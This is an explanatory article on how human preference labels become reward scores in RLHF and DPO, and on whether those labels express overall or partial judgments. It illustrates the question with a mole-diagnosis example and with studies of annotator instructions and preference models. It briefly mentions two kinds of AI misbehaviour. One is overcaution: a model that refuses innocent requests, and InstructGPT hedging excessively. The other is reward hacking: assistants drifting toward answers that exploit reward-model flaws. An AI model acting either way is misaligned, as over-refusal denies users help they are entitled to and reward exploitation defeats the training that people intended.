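# Whether human preference labels express all-things-considered rankings in reward modelling

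## How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

Reward modelling is a stage in the training of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person picks. They use many thousands of these picks to train a separate model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, with higher numbers for the kind of answer people picked. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it where no test can settle which answer is right. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* opens with an example, two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can't check which poem is better in the way it can check a sum.

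Each pick an annotator makes is recorded as a preference label. The usual mathematics treats a label as a slightly unreliable report of the annotator's existing ranking, which covers every pair of answers. Developers then use the resulting reward as if that ranking also accounted for everything that matters about an answer. Whether labels report such a ranking is disputed.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a mole on their arm has darkened and grown, and asks what it might be. Answer A is thorough and blunt. It goes through the possible causes, including melanoma, and explains what each would mean. Answer B is cautious. It lists no causes and urges the user to have a doctor look at the mole this week. An annotator reads both and clicks on A.

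### From labels to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. A ranking cannot record a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, even if the annotator would have chosen that way when comparing one pair at a time. To build the reward model, the team removed a language model's final layer, which predicts words, and trained the network to output one number instead.

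The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt and r(x,A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives each answer a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. A gap of 1.1 in A's favour gives A a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 75% chance, or odds of three to one, corresponds to a gap of ln 3, which is about 1.1.

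Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the model scores A 1.1 higher than B, which means it gives A a 0.75 probability of being chosen. A label for A then adds −log 0.75, or 0.29, to the training loss, and a label for B adds −log 0.25, or 1.39. Each label also moves the gap towards the chosen answer, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other answer. A label for A raises the gap in proportion to 0.25, and a label for B lowers it in proportion to 0.75, so the two effects cancel when A gets three labels for every one that B gets. The gap therefore measures how often people chose A, not how much better they thought it was. A trivial difference on which every annotator agrees will produce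 a larger gap than a serious one on which they split three to one.

Annotators do not need to see the same pair many times for this to work, because the reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, using the simple case where the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the answer. Fitting the scores is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The click on A raises the weight of whatever A has more of than B, which might be medical detail, frankness or length. This also raises the scores of other answers with those features, including answers that nobody compared.

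The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the gaps between the scores nor the loss. The InstructGPT team set the average score of the human-written answers to zero. Pairwise labels therefore determine how the two answers about the mole compare with each other, but not how either compares with a good answer to another question.

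### What the score is for

Once the reward model exists, the developers let the assistant answer prompts, score its answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The InstructGPT team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes the changes in small steps. The target has two parts:

average of r(x,y) − β × (distance from the starting model).

Here y is the assistant's answer, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Liu and colleagues explain that without the second part, the assistant may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's flaws and are no better for anybody.

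*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result about this target: the best possible assistant gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training to this optimum therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). With a gap of 1.1 and β at 1, the odds triple. With β at 0.1, they grow about 60,000-fold. These values of β are illustrative and real training only approximates the optimum, but in general a positive gap raises A's odds, and a smaller β raises them more. An answer that won three clicks out of four can become one the assistant gives almost every time, so it matters a good deal what the clicks meant.

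The same result lets developers do without a separate reward model. Solve it for the score, and r(x,y) becomes β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability over its old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the gap between two answers that term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what is left into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)]),

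where π is the assistant in training and π₀ the starting model. They then train the assistant directly on the labels with the same loss as before. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is cheaper and simpler. It rests on the same assumption about people, though, since the assistant's own probabilities now play the part of the score, and Liu and colleagues list the single hidden score among the things DPO inherits.

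### What one number per answer implies

Two terms from philosophy help to state that assumption. A pro tanto judgment is a verdict on which option is better in one respect. An all-things-considered judgment is a verdict on which is better once every relevant consideration has its due weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of designs for a new building, which one can rank by cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety without necessarily being able to combine these into an overall ranking. A pro tanto consideration keeps its force even when it is outweighed. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Weighing Reasons*, an innocent person's right to life presumably outweighs the good of killing them to save two strangers and is presumably outweighed when the killing would save a billion, but it counts against the killing in both cases. In the case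 of the mole, A may be better for information and B better for safety, and both statements remain true whichever answer is better overall.

A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Indifference is the judgment that two options are equally good, while incomparability is the judgment that neither is better and they are not equal. If A and B are equally good, a slight improvement to A, such as correcting a clumsy sentence, makes it better than B, but if they are incomparable, they may still be incomparable after the correction.

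A missing ranking can also reflect ignorance rather than incomparability. An annotator who does not know how dangerous a darkened mole is may be unable to rank the answers today, but could do so easily after ten minutes of reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a case where a definite answer exists but the person doesn't know it. It distinguishes such cases from those where a person cannot weigh the options' advantages against each other, such as deciding whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

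Completeness and transitivity matter for reward models because a ranking of a finite set of options can be written as one number per option, with higher numbers for better options and equal numbers for equally good ones, exactly when it has both properties. Any ranking given by numbers has them, since any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. Conversely, if a ranking is complete and transitive, each option can be numbered by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's number is no lower. If A is strictly better, its number is higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not. Infinite sets can need a further condition, but answers up to a fixed length form a finite set.

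Numerical scores cannot represent preferences that form a circle. Take three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 a nicer blue ball than box 1, and in each comparison the remaining balls are equally attractive. Someone who goes by the visible difference will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these training methods, lists this mechanism, in which different attributes decide different comparisons, as one way human choices break the Bradley–Terry assumption. Each preference requires a positive gap between two scores, but the three gaps must add up to zero. If the data contain each of the three choices equally often, the best-fitting scores are all the same, and the reward model treats the boxes as equally good.

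A reward model also cannot represent incomparability. It gives each answer a number, and any two numbers are equal or one is larger, so it will rank the two answers about the mole even if no annotator could. The model's ranking is therefore no evidence that the annotators had one.

In the lecture, Lambert lists completeness and transitivity among the conditions of the classic theorem that RLHF relies on to justify a single score. He holds that essentially none of the conditions is met, since people's preferences change over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They think that many labelling tasks plausibly do fit the standard assumptions, especially when one answer is clearly better, and that the problems arise mainly in questions of value and in unfamiliar cases.

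The formula barely constrains which considerations go into the ranking. If every annotator judged only by informativeness, with the right amount of error, the Bradley–Terry model could fit their labels perfectly, and r would be a good measure of informativeness. The mathematics requires the ranking to be complete, but developers add the assumption that it is all-things-considered afterwards, when they treat r as something an assistant should have more of.

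### Scope, completeness and disagreement

The annotator's click on A could have meant any of these:

- A is the better answer overall. The annotator weighed the information against the risk of frightening the user or of delaying a visit to the doctor, and came down on A's side.
- A is more informative. The annotator judged that and nothing else, and might still think B the better reply to send.
- The annotator could not rank the two. The form had no button for that, so they picked one at random.
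- A made the better impression at that moment, perhaps because it was longer, and the same annotator would click on B next week.

All four enter the training data as the same record, which lists the prompt, A as chosen and B as rejected. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises pairwise comparisons in general for leaving out why the annotator preferred an answer, how strongly, and whether the choice was a personal taste or a view about the public good. Collecting preferences on a finer scale would recover some of this, but according to Lambert nearly everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training. Some labelling forms offer a tie, and some models can learn from ties.

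These readings differ in scope, meaning how many considerations the annotator takes into account, and in completeness, meaning whether the annotator has a ranking to report. Scope separates "better overall" from "more informative". The two can fail independently. An annotator who looks only at informativeness may have a definite ranking on that one criterion, while an annotator who conscientiously weighs everything may, for that reason, end up with no ranking. If the label records only a passing impression, it is also doubtful whether whatever prompted the choice will last.

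Disagreement between annotators is separate from these two questions, although the literature often treats all three together. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When two of them chose differently, they may have held opposite overall rankings or judged different aspects, or one may have chosen at random, and the agreement rate is the same in each case. High agreement would not show that annotators reported overall rankings either, because forty people who all judged only which answer was more informative would agree very well without reporting one.

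Pooling many people's labels requires an extra assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a score fitted to pooled labels depends on a rule for combining people, which the sampling and the loss function determine, perhaps without anyone having chosen it on purpose. Liu and colleagues review ways to handle this. One gives each annotator a reliability parameter, so that some people's choices follow the common score more closely than others'. Another fits a personalised reward model with separate scores for separate people. Both deal with differences between annotators, but they still assign each annotator a complete ranking and treat every label as a noisy report of it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether the responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine or personalise them.

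## The view that a label reports an overall ranking

Whether annotators' choices are preferences depends partly on what counts as a preference. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses of the word. Someone who prefers yellow roses to red ones may enjoy them more. An admissions rule that gives a group preference improves its members' chances. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad is asking which she will have. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it to be better. Such a judgment can be partial, based on one criterion, or total, based on everything the person considers relevant. In Hausman's example, Margaret Thatcher might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds but favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. She would have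 had to resolve that conflict to reach a total ranking.

Hausman thinks that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations. Economists explain a choice by the person's beliefs, constraints and preferences, and he argues that these three can determine the choice only if the preferences include everything else that influences it. Suppose Jill enjoys steak more than lentils but orders the lentils on moral grounds. In everyday speech, we would say she preferred the steak and acted against her preference, but on Hausman's account she preferred the lentils, because her moral commitment is part of the ranking.

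By definition, an annotator's click expresses an overall preference, which gives the standard view of preference labels some initial support. The annotator who clicked on A, the blunt answer about the mole, may have cared about information, tone and the risk of delay, in whatever proportions. If caution had mattered more to them, they would have clicked on B.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, largely accepts that the definition establishes less than it seems to. A ranking is total as opposed to partial, and a total ranking can still be careless. It may rest on a whim or ignore important facts, and the person might abandon it on reflection. An annotator who never thought about what happens if the user puts off seeing a doctor can still have a total ranking of A and B, but not an all-things-considered one, if that means giving every relevant consideration its due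 weight. Hausman treats completeness as an idealisation that is reasonable when the options are few and the context is fixed, as for a car buyer with a short list. An annotator comparing two answers has even fewer options, but a reward model needs one ranking that covers every answer it might score.

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that preferences in economics are not judgments of this kind and need no explicit definition. He argues in part that nobody does the enormous amount of weighing that a complete total ranking would require. Hausman replies that calling preferences total implies nothing about the process that produced them. He regards it as a modelling choice that is useful for predicting what people will choose but very poor for understanding how they deliberate. That may well answer Angner, but it is little help to developers, who need to know whether the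 annotator weighed the risk to the user at all.

Hausman insists that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know the chooser's beliefs. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. An annotator also chooses in a particular situation, usually a paid job with instructions. If the instructions put helpfulness first, the annotator's total evaluation may favour clicking on A even though they think B is the better reply, so the click doesn't establish that they rank answer A above answer B.

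### Inconsistent choices as noise

People often choose differently when they see the same pair twice, which looks awkward for a view on which each choice reports an existing ranking. Random utility theory, a standard approach to choice in economics, deals with this by adding noise. Each time the annotator reads the answers, they form an impression of each one, made up of a stable score and a random error:

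impression of A = r(x,A) + ε_A

impression of B = r(x,B) + ε_B

An annotator clicks on A when A makes the better impression, which happens when the difference in errors, ε_B − ε_A, is smaller than the difference in scores, r(x,A) − r(x,B). If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), their difference follows a logistic distribution. With the usual choice of scale, the probability of a click on A is σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator who scores A higher by 1.1 will click on B one time in four, even though their scores stay the same.

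The theory can be tested because score gaps add up, so odds multiply. If people choose A over B by three to one and B over a third answer C by three to one, they should choose A over C by nine to one, or 90% of the time. If they choose A only 60% of the time, no assignment of single scores fits all three results. Testing this pair by pair takes many labels for each pair, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one of the roughly 40 contractors.

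Even a good fit would not explain why the labels vary. The score gap measures only how often people pick one answer over the other, and random utility theory adds an explanation of why their choices vary. If A gets three clicks out of four, the annotators may all favour A slightly and sometimes slip, or three-quarters of them may firmly favour A and a quarter firmly favour B, with no slips. A stable score could also measure informativeness alone, so the case for reading labels as overall rankings needs support from outside the formula.

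### What developers ask annotators to do

The instructions given to labellers are an obvious source of evidence, but companies rarely publish them. Lambert cites InstructGPT's as one of the first public examples, and says that OpenAI later deleted the document and he recovered a copy. Although they date from 2022, they show in unusual detail how a developer asked for an overall verdict.

InstructGPT's contractors first gave each answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped them before training the reward model. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and skip the prompt if that was very unclear.

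The paper prints an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which contractors compared finished models. OpenAI asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, explained each term with examples, and gave guidance for when they conflict. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Contractors were to favour the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help them with the task, and otherwise to use their best judgment. All nineteen contractors who answered a survey about the work agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

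Contractors who follow these instructions have to weigh several aspects against each other, so it would be odd to read their labels as reports on informativeness alone.

The request is much shorter in a more recent research dataset from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people like it when an assistant uses what it remembers about them. For questions from their own ChatGPT history, its 87 participants compared an answer written with access to their personal memories with one written without it. After noting that the answers differed in their use of memory, the instructions read: "Judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user." Participants could choose "much better" or "slightly better" for either answer, or "about the same", which they chose in 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept. The instructions gave no criteria or order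 of priority. Participants also knew what they had wanted from the question, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what strangers wanted.

The results give the overall reading some support. The researchers used the 291 pairs on which participants had a strong preference to train a simple model to predict the choices of people it had not seen. Using features concerning memory, such as whether the answer's assumptions about the user were justified, the model predicted 62.5% of the choices. It predicted 67.0% using features such as length, format and general quality, and 72.8% using both sets. This result would be expected if each participant weighed the use of memory against the answer's other qualities, but also if some participants chose by memory and others by format, because the model pools everybody's choices. Participants who repeated the task three days later stuck to strong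 preferences more often than to slight ones (74% against 59%), which fits random utility theory.

Both sets of instructions ask which answer the annotator would like to *receive*, which isn't quite the same as asking which is better. A nurse labelling the pair about the mole might prefer to receive A, since she can judge the possible causes herself, and still think B is the better answer to send to a stranger. Her label would then reflect her overall judgement of which answer suits her, but a developer who wants to know what to tell the public needs her judgement of which answer suits other people.

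### Weighing what the rules leave out

The main reason to ask for an overall verdict, rather than separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and safety, is that nobody knows how to write the rule that would combine them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as a way to bring in human preferences where an explicit reward function is hard to write. For example, how much clarity makes up for one slightly misleading sentence depends on the sentence, who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A person can take all of this into account when comparing two complete answers, even if they couldn't state the rule they followed. Lambert adds that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

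*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers a view of the reward function that fits this argument. On this view, the function combines distinct evaluative judgments to generate a person's preferences, whereas standard theory treats it as only a summary of them. The paper offers this view only as a first pass, and notes that the function is still limited by what a reward or utility function can represent.

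The argument also implies a kind of neutrality, since developers would not need to decide how much honesty is worth if the annotators' labels determined it. Lambert and colleagues quote a 2018 proposal for reward modelling in which Jan Leike and others claimed that their approach was agnostic about ethical theory and the user's preferences, given enough feedback.

InstructGPT's training labels did not report an overall ranking. OpenAI's team told the contractors who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". They explain that prioritizing harmlessness in training would have required difficult design decisions, particularly about when the model should refuse a request. The right level of caution differs between applications, and a model trained to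 refuse might also start refusing innocent requests.

An annotator might give A, the thorough answer about the mole, 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and B, the cautious one, 5 and 7. A wins by 21 to 17 if helpfulness counts double, but B wins by 19 to 18 if harmlessness does. OpenAI gave its contractors priorities and exceptions rather than numerical weights, but the effect is similar. This annotator has reason to rank A first under the training instructions, but B first under the evaluation instructions, because medical advice falls outside the exception for much more helpful answers. Each label is an overall verdict, but it depends on the order of priority OpenAI chose, even though the annotator's opinion of the two answers stays the same.

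The team write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, as well as to the contractors', because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. For a separate test on toxic text, they set yet another priority, telling contractors to rank a slightly less toxic continuation above a slightly more plausible one if all the continuations were plausible.

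Even so, the rules left much to the contractors' judgment. OpenAI's guidance depended on whether an answer was "much more" helpful or "slightly less" harmless, and contractors had to decide case by case what qualified. The argument from weighing is therefore partly right, since the labels contain human judgment that nobody could have written down in advance. But it doesn't show that the labels are neutral, because a training label for A meant that A was better given that helpfulness came first, and the reward model learned from the label without any record of that condition.

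### Averaging out errors

A defender of the standard view can admit that single labels are unreliable but point out that developers collect many of them. If an annotator picks the answer they really rank higher 75% of the time, and errors are independent, the majority of three labels will be right 84% of the time and the majority of eleven about 97%. When most pairs get only one label, as in InstructGPT, there is no majority to take, but the reward model reduces the effect of errors in a comparable way by learning from similar pairs.

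InstructGPT's figures suggest that contractors' labels had something in common that a reward model could learn. Contractors whom OpenAI had chosen partly for their agreement with its researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group hired without any screening agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so the screening probably doesn't explain the agreement. The team also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people.

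Averaging only removes errors that are as likely to favour one answer as the other, though. Let u be an annotator's considered score for an answer, and suppose they also add a bonus b for every extra hundred words, without noticing. Their choices then follow

u + b × length + random error.

More labels reduce the effect of the random error and give a more precise estimate of u + b × length, but they never isolate u. InstructGPT may be an example of this. Its team told contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and suspects that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. More labels collected under the same instruction would probably have reinforced the hedging.

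It can be hard to tell whether a preference is an error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two features most strongly associated with people's choices were more headings and greater length. Headings may have impressed participants more than they should have, or they may have made the answers easier to use. The labels fit both explanations, and a developer who wants to correct for length has to decide how much of the preference for longer answers is genuine.

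### The need to choose

One might defend overall labels even for pairs that annotators find impossible to rank, because the system needs a ranking in order to act and a forced choice supplies one. For example, when someone with a darkened mole is waiting for a reply, the assistant has to send something.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates what this view leaves out with the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon. They may find the two cities incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them, and pick one arbitrarily. Or they may find the choice hard at first and bring themselves to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. They take the same trip in each case, and an AI trained only on their behaviour cannot reliably tell the cases apart.

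Hausman's own account of choice supports the point. He takes economists to assume that someone who knowingly chooses an option does not prefer any other available option. On that assumption, an annotator who freely chooses A over B does not prefer B. To infer that they consider A at least as good as B, we must also assume that their preferences are complete. Otherwise, they may prefer A, consider the answers equally good, or be unable to rank them. The forced choice can't establish completeness, because we have to assume completeness to interpret the choice as a ranking.

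Acting doesn't require a complete ranking either. The assistant only needs to find an option that no other option beats, and any finite set of options has at least one if the person's strict preferences don't run in a circle. If A and B are unranked against each other and both are better than a third answer that tells the user not to worry, the assistant has good reason to avoid the third answer and may send either of the others. It could pick one at random, ask whether the user would like to hear the possible causes, or urge them to see a doctor this week and then offer the longer explanation.

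Asking is itself another answer, C, which the system must compare with A and B. But C may be clearly better than both even if nobody can rank A against B, and then the missing ranking doesn't affect what the assistant should do. When no such option exists, ordinary RLHF already allows an arbitrary pick. If two answers have equal scores, the odds between them stay as they were in the starting model, and the assistant can sample from them. A developer may have good reasons to want a firmer rule, such as giving every user with a suspicious mole the same advice. The developer can then adopt a policy of sending B without attributing it to an annotator who had no view.

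## The view that a label answers only the question asked

The same annotator had reason to rank A first under OpenAI's training instructions and B first under its evaluation instructions. One explanation is that a label answers only the question on the form. If the question is which answer is more helpful, a click on A means that the annotator found A more helpful, but it doesn't show which answer they would call better overall.

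The distinction behind this view goes back to the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who in *The Right and the Good* (1930) separated prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and helping people in need, from what a person ought to do all things considered. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend and comes across an accident on the way. They ought to stop and help, but the promise still counts in favour of going on, and Ross thought they would owe the friend something for breaking it. Philosophers now usually call such considerations pro tanto, because "prima facie" suggests a duty that only appears to be one.

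Ross gave no general rule for ranking these duties against each other, so knowing which of them favour an act doesn't settle whether to do it. He also thought that people can be much surer of what counts in favour of an act than of what they ought to do overall. An annotator might be certain that A tells the user more about the mole but much less sure which answer to send. A developer who asks about one aspect may therefore get more reliable labels, but they won't settle which answer is better overall.

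On this view, if the same annotator labels A better on helpfulness and B better on safety, the labels don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Random utility theory would attribute the difference to error.

### What annotators have to judge

Whether a label is a pro tanto judgment then depends on the question's wording, which varies widely between datasets. Anthropic collected its helpful and harmless data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), by having crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with things like editing a document and chose the "more helpful and honest (i.e. better)" reply. Workers on the other task tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by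 asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the "more harmful (i.e. worse)" one. Anthropic kept the two datasets separate but did not define the terms, and mostly let workers interpret them as they saw fit.

The questions are about particular aspects, but the words in brackets are overall verdicts. A worker who found a reply informative but reckless could choose it as the more helpful or reject it as the worse one, and we couldn't tell from the label whether they had considered safety. The helpfulness question also includes honesty, which is a separate aspect. The harmfulness question is narrower and doesn't cover whether the less harmful reply was any good. Bai and colleagues point out that having workers pick the worse reply at each turn was useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

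DeepMind asked raters the narrower question of whether Sparrow, its 2022 dialogue assistant, had broken a particular rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes two of the rules, "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". DeepMind also collected ordinary comparisons between replies. A judgment about a rule is a clear case of a pro tanto judgment, though it isn't a preference label because it concerns a single reply. Under a similar rule against medical advice, a rater would have to mark A, the thorough answer about the mole, as a violation even if they thought breaking the rule was right in this case. The rater would be in the same position as Ross's promise-breaker, and the record would not include how serious the breach was or what the user gained from it.

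PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has separate labels for which of two answers is more helpful and which is safer. Both labels apply to the same pair of answers, whereas Anthropic's workers answered the two questions about different conversations. A developer can therefore find the pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, but the labels do not show whether helpfulness or safety should take priority.

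Rating helpfulness separately from safety takes some effort. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the same separation to models that handle images as well as text, has a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3. When using it, raters must disregard safety concerns, moral responsibility and any attempt to discourage harmful behaviour. An answer without depth or detail gets a 0 whether or not it raises safety issues, and a 1 usually requires some reasoning, context or a practical next step. A might therefore get a 3 and B, which only urges the user to see a doctor this week, a 1. That 1 would not show that the rater thought B was a poor answer to send.

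NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (2024) goes further and divides the quality of an answer itself into separate ratings. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The ratings for complexity and verbosity are hardly even pro tanto judgments, since length can make an answer better or worse. None of the five ratings is about safety. For the preference data of its successor, HelpSteer3 (2025), NVIDIA asked annotators to compare two answers overall, on a scale that includes how much better one is, and to write down their reasons, which recover some of the information that a label alone leaves out.

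Coyne cites the original HelpSteer dataset as evidence that helpfulness has several components. If so, an annotator asked only about helpfulness still has to weigh considerations against each other. To say which answer about the mole is more helpful, they have to weigh A's detail against B's clear advice about what to do next. Their judgment is pro tanto compared with "better overall", but it is still a verdict on several narrower considerations, and they might be unable to reach one.

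The view therefore fits some datasets better than others. It allows that some labels are overall verdicts rather than pro tanto judgments, since InstructGPT's contractors and HelpSteer3's annotators had to give overall verdicts. But it implies that nobody can tell which kind of judgment a label expresses without knowing the question, which developers often don't disclose. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation, examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to meaningfully evaluate deployed systems from different points of view.

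### Judging the outcome or the decision

People may also answer a different question from the one a developer has in mind. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments with simple computer games, in which people compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour rather than two pieces of text. Researchers who train agents this way usually assume that people prefer the stretch in which the agent collected more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared this assumption with the alternative that people prefer the stretch in which the agent made better decisions.

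Call the two stretches S₁ and S₂. The partial return of a stretch is the sum of the rewards within it:

return(S) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

P(S₁ over S₂) = σ(return(S₁) − return(S₂)).

Regret measures how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. Let V\*(s) be the most reward the agent could still collect from position s onwards. When every move has a predictable result,

regret(S) = V\*(start) − [return(S) + V\*(end)]

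P(S₁ over S₂) = σ(regret(S₂) − regret(S₁)).

The order is reversed because less regret is better. An agent that makes the best available move at every step loses nothing, so its regret is zero.

For example, a delivery van loses 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick, and gets 50 for the step that reaches its destination. It starts five steps away, and the best route crosses one brick square, so it can collect at most 45. In S₁ it takes the first three steps of that route, including the brick one. Its partial return is −4, and it can still collect up to 49. In S₂ it drives three steps the wrong way on ordinary road. Its partial return is −3, but it now has to come back, so it can still collect only up to 42. The regret of S₁ is 45 − (−4 + 49) = 0, and that of S₂ is 45 − (−3 + 42) = 6. Someone who goes by partial return will choose S₁ 27% of the time, while someone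 who goes by regret will choose it more than 99% of the time.

When luck affects the outcome, regret is instead the sum over all steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), where Q\*(s,a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in position s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win gives a high return, but it has positive regret because it was still a bad decision.

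Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game much like the one above, with the points given as dollars, and drove the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes on a ten-by-ten grid. For each pair, they could prefer one route, call them the same or answer "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and removed people who had not understood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

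The regret model predicted the choices better than the partial return model. Its average loss on choices it had not been fitted to was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a model that gives every choice a probability of one half. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the recorded choices, so neither model predicted very well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to favour the route that left the van in a better position, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

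Both models start from the same rewards but differ over how people use them to compare two routes. If participants mostly judged the driving and a developer reads their labels as judgments of the points collected, the developer will learn the wrong values even though the participants understood the game. Neither model allows for a participant who has no ranking, so the experiment is evidence about which ranking a label expresses, not about whether people always have one.

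### Changing what people judge

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the labelling form could influence which they judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to exert this influence. In an experiment, they taught all participants the same rewards, so that any difference between groups would come from how people turned those rewards into choices.

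In the first experiment, the researchers showed one group each route's partial return and another group its regret as they chose, without telling them to use the number. A control group saw only the routes. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which route scored higher on it. In a follow-up, they taught the method in the delivery game but collected the labels in a different game, set in space.

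The researchers also tried changing only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to go by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage people to go by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of labels that matched the intended criterion, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

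| Intervention | Participants per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it in another game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

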